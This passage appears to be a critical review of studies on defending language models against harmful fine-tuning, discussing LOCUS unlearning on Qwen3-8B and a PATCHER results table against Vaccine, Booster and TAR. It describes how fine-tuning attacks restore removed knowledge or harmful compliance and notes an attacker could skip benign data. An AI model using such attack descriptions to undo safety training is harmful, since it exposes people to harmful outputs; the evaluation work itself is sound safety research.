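The LOCUS results also show why claims based on a model's internals need caution. After LOCUS, simple classifiers trained on activations from Qwen3-8B's middle layers picked the right biosecurity answer only about 31.5% of the time, close to chance. The paper treats this as evidence that the knowledge is structurally gone. But three quarters of the lost accuracy returned within 100 steps of fine-tuning, and 100 examples are unlikely to have taught the model that much from scratch. The experiment didn't include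 a model retrained without the knowledge, which would have settled the question.

### Harmful data before benign data

PATCHER prepares a model for attack by simulating one. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the change in each weight. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to give safe answers with and without those changes added to its weights. It repeats this cycle 15 times.

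The PATCHER study also tested whether the order of the attacker's data matters. They fine-tuned defended versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 400 steps on harmful examples and 1,600 steps on grade-school mathematics, in both orders. The table gives the final attack success rate, averaged over three sets of prompts.

| Defence | Mathematics first, harmful data last (%) | Harmful data first, mathematics last (%) |
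|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 44.5 | 30.2 |
| Vaccine | 75.5 | 72.6 |
| Booster | 63.5 | 40.9 |
| TAR | 87.7 | 74.8 |
| PATCHER | 30.8 | 21.9 |

All five models were safer when the mathematics came last. The researchers conclude that this training partly restored their safety. That is plausible, and it would mean that a harmful behaviour returned and then faded during further fine-tuning. But they don't report a score between the two stages, so we don't know how harmful the models were after the first 400 steps. The scores in the other column can't replace it, because those models had already trained on mathematics for 1,600 steps, which may itself have weakened their safety.

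Fine-tuning on mathematics did not remove the harmful behaviour. PATCHER's model still complied with more than a fifth of the harmful prompts, and TAR's with three quarters. Even if the models had gone back to refusing every harmful prompt, the behaviour might only have been suppressed and easy to restore. An attacker could also stop fine-tuning after the harmful data and skip the mathematics.

The main evidence for PATCHER comes from a different attack, which fine-tunes the model for 2,000 steps on a mixture of 200 harmful and 800 mathematical examples. Over five random seeds, the attack's success rate averaged 21% with PATCHER, compared with 51% after ordinary safety training. That is a large improvement at this budget and learning rate, but it was measured only at the end of the attack. It also depends on counting only answers with the judge's top score of 5 as successes. If answers that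 scored 4 count too, PATCHER's rate rises to 37%.
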